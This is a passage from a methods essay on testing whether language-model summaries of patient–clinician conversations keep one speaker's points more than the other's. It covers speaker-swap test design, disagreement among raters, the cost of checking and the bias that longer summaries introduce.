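A reliable comparison needs many more conversations. If a model really kept 60% of what clinicians said and 50% of what patients said, a test would need nearly 400 items from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or close to 80 conversations as short as this one. In practice it would need more, because items from the same conversation tend to be kept or dropped together.

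### Swapping the speakers

A model's summaries could keep much more of what clinicians say than of what patients say without the model favouring clinicians, because the two groups say different kinds of things. A blood test, for example, may belong in a note more often than a worry does. Matched conversations, in which the same statement comes from the patient in one version and the clinician in the other, help to separate the effect of what was said from the effect of who said it.

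*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) shows how to build paired test cases. It tests whether models assess emergency patients differently by sex, using pairs of case descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex and first name. The complaint, vital signs, history, medicines and allergies stay the same. The pairs exclude conditions such as pregnancy, where changing the patient's sex would make no sense. Other versions change only the sex or only the name, which helps show whether a model is reacting to one or the other.

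*HALF* (2025) applies the same approach to summaries, using 683 pairs of news articles in which the main character is a man in one version and a woman in the other. A fair model should mention the character in its one-sentence summary of each version.

There is already some reason to expect differences. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, experts found that language models had trouble giving emotionally important events enough emphasis. To the researchers' surprise, the models altered emotional expression more in men's life stories than in women's, though the men's and women's stories also differed. Larger models weren't necessarily fairer.

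In conversations between patients and clinicians, the most useful swap would give the same remark to the other speaker. In one version the patient says she is afraid of falling, and in the other the clinician says, "I'm worried you might fall." If summaries keep the clinician's version more often, that suggests a preference based on who is speaking. Some remarks can't be swapped this way. A patient can't order her own blood test, and "I would rather stop" means something else when a clinician says it.

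Some conversations are easier to reorder than others. The opening statements at a meeting can often go in any order, but most remarks in a consultation answer earlier ones, so moving them would produce nonsense. To test an assistant that compresses its own history, researchers can move a standing request to different points in the conversation, as in the CONPACT test.

Testers also need to summarise each unchanged conversation several times, because models often produce different summaries of the same text. A fear that disappears from the summary after a swap might have disappeared anyway. Only a difference larger than this ordinary variation would suggest that the swap mattered.

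### When raters disagree about importance

Rating the importance of details is the least reliable part of the test. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models rated how serious it would be to get the same details wrong, and their agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of items. Those differences mean the comparison isn't quite fair, but the improvement is big enough that the rubric probably accounts for much of it.

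Under the rubric, the grader marks an item "critical" if the error might change what the next clinician does or would create a risk. If neither applies, the grader marks the item "supporting" if the error would seriously weaken the note as a record, and "peripheral" if it would not.

By these rules, the woman's wish to stop the tablet is arguably critical, because the next clinician might ask whether she had stopped it. Her husband would probably be graded as a supporting detail, because the rubric treats social details such as living alone that way unless some immediate action depends on them. The method flags a note only when a critical fact is missing, so it wouldn't flag one for leaving him out.

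Agreement with a rubric shows that people or models can apply its rules consistently, but not that the rules are right or that the patient would accept them. If the woman rates her husband 3 for importance and the clinician rates him 1, neither is mistaken, and averaging their ratings to 2 would hide the disagreement the test is meant to reveal. It makes more sense to train graders until they agree on whether an item is in the summary, and to report each speaker's importance ratings without averaging them.

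### Cost, and the advantage of saying more

Automatic checking is fairly cheap. Listing the facts and checking them one by one cost about 45 cents a note, compared with just under 5 cents for the single prompt. Lin and colleagues spent between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The proposed test would cost more because it requires three questions about each item, repeated for every swap.

Human checking is the bigger expense. A physician working with the census team made 70 judgements in 58 minutes. At that speed, checking 40 items in each of 100 conversations would take about 55 hours for a single model, not including any ranking. Models would have to do most of the checking, with people reviewing a random sample that includes some items the models had marked as present.

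Any test that rewards a summary for what it keeps also rewards length. Hossain and colleagues built a system that finds medical concepts missing from a draft and tells a model to add them. In every test, the revised notes recovered more of what clinicians had written, but only about one extra claim per note. Depending on the model, the system added an average of 22 to 50 claims to each note. The transcripts supported three-quarters of the additions. The rest were either inventions or true statements that the judge had failed to confirm. With so many additions for so little gain, a busy clinician might well prefer the original draft.

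Dividing the score by the number of words would be a poor fix. The 13-word dizziness note keeps six items, nearly one for every two words. The 36-word version that both speakers might accept keeps all twelve, one for every three words. The note would therefore score higher, even though it leaves out most of what the woman said.

A better test gives every model the same strict word limit, then repeats the task with a looser one. The strict limit makes the model leave things out, which shows whose points it drops first. The looser limit shows whether it uses the extra room to restore those points or to say more about the ones it had already kept.

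The patient's score can't be the only target, because under a word limit, keeping more of the patient's account can leave less room for the clinician's. Another 13-word note could read, "Dizzy; suspects tablet, unsure. Skips doses, fears falling. Wants to stop. Advised continue." It keeps six of the patient's seven items but only one of the clinician's five, and the next clinician wouldn't know that a blood test was planned.
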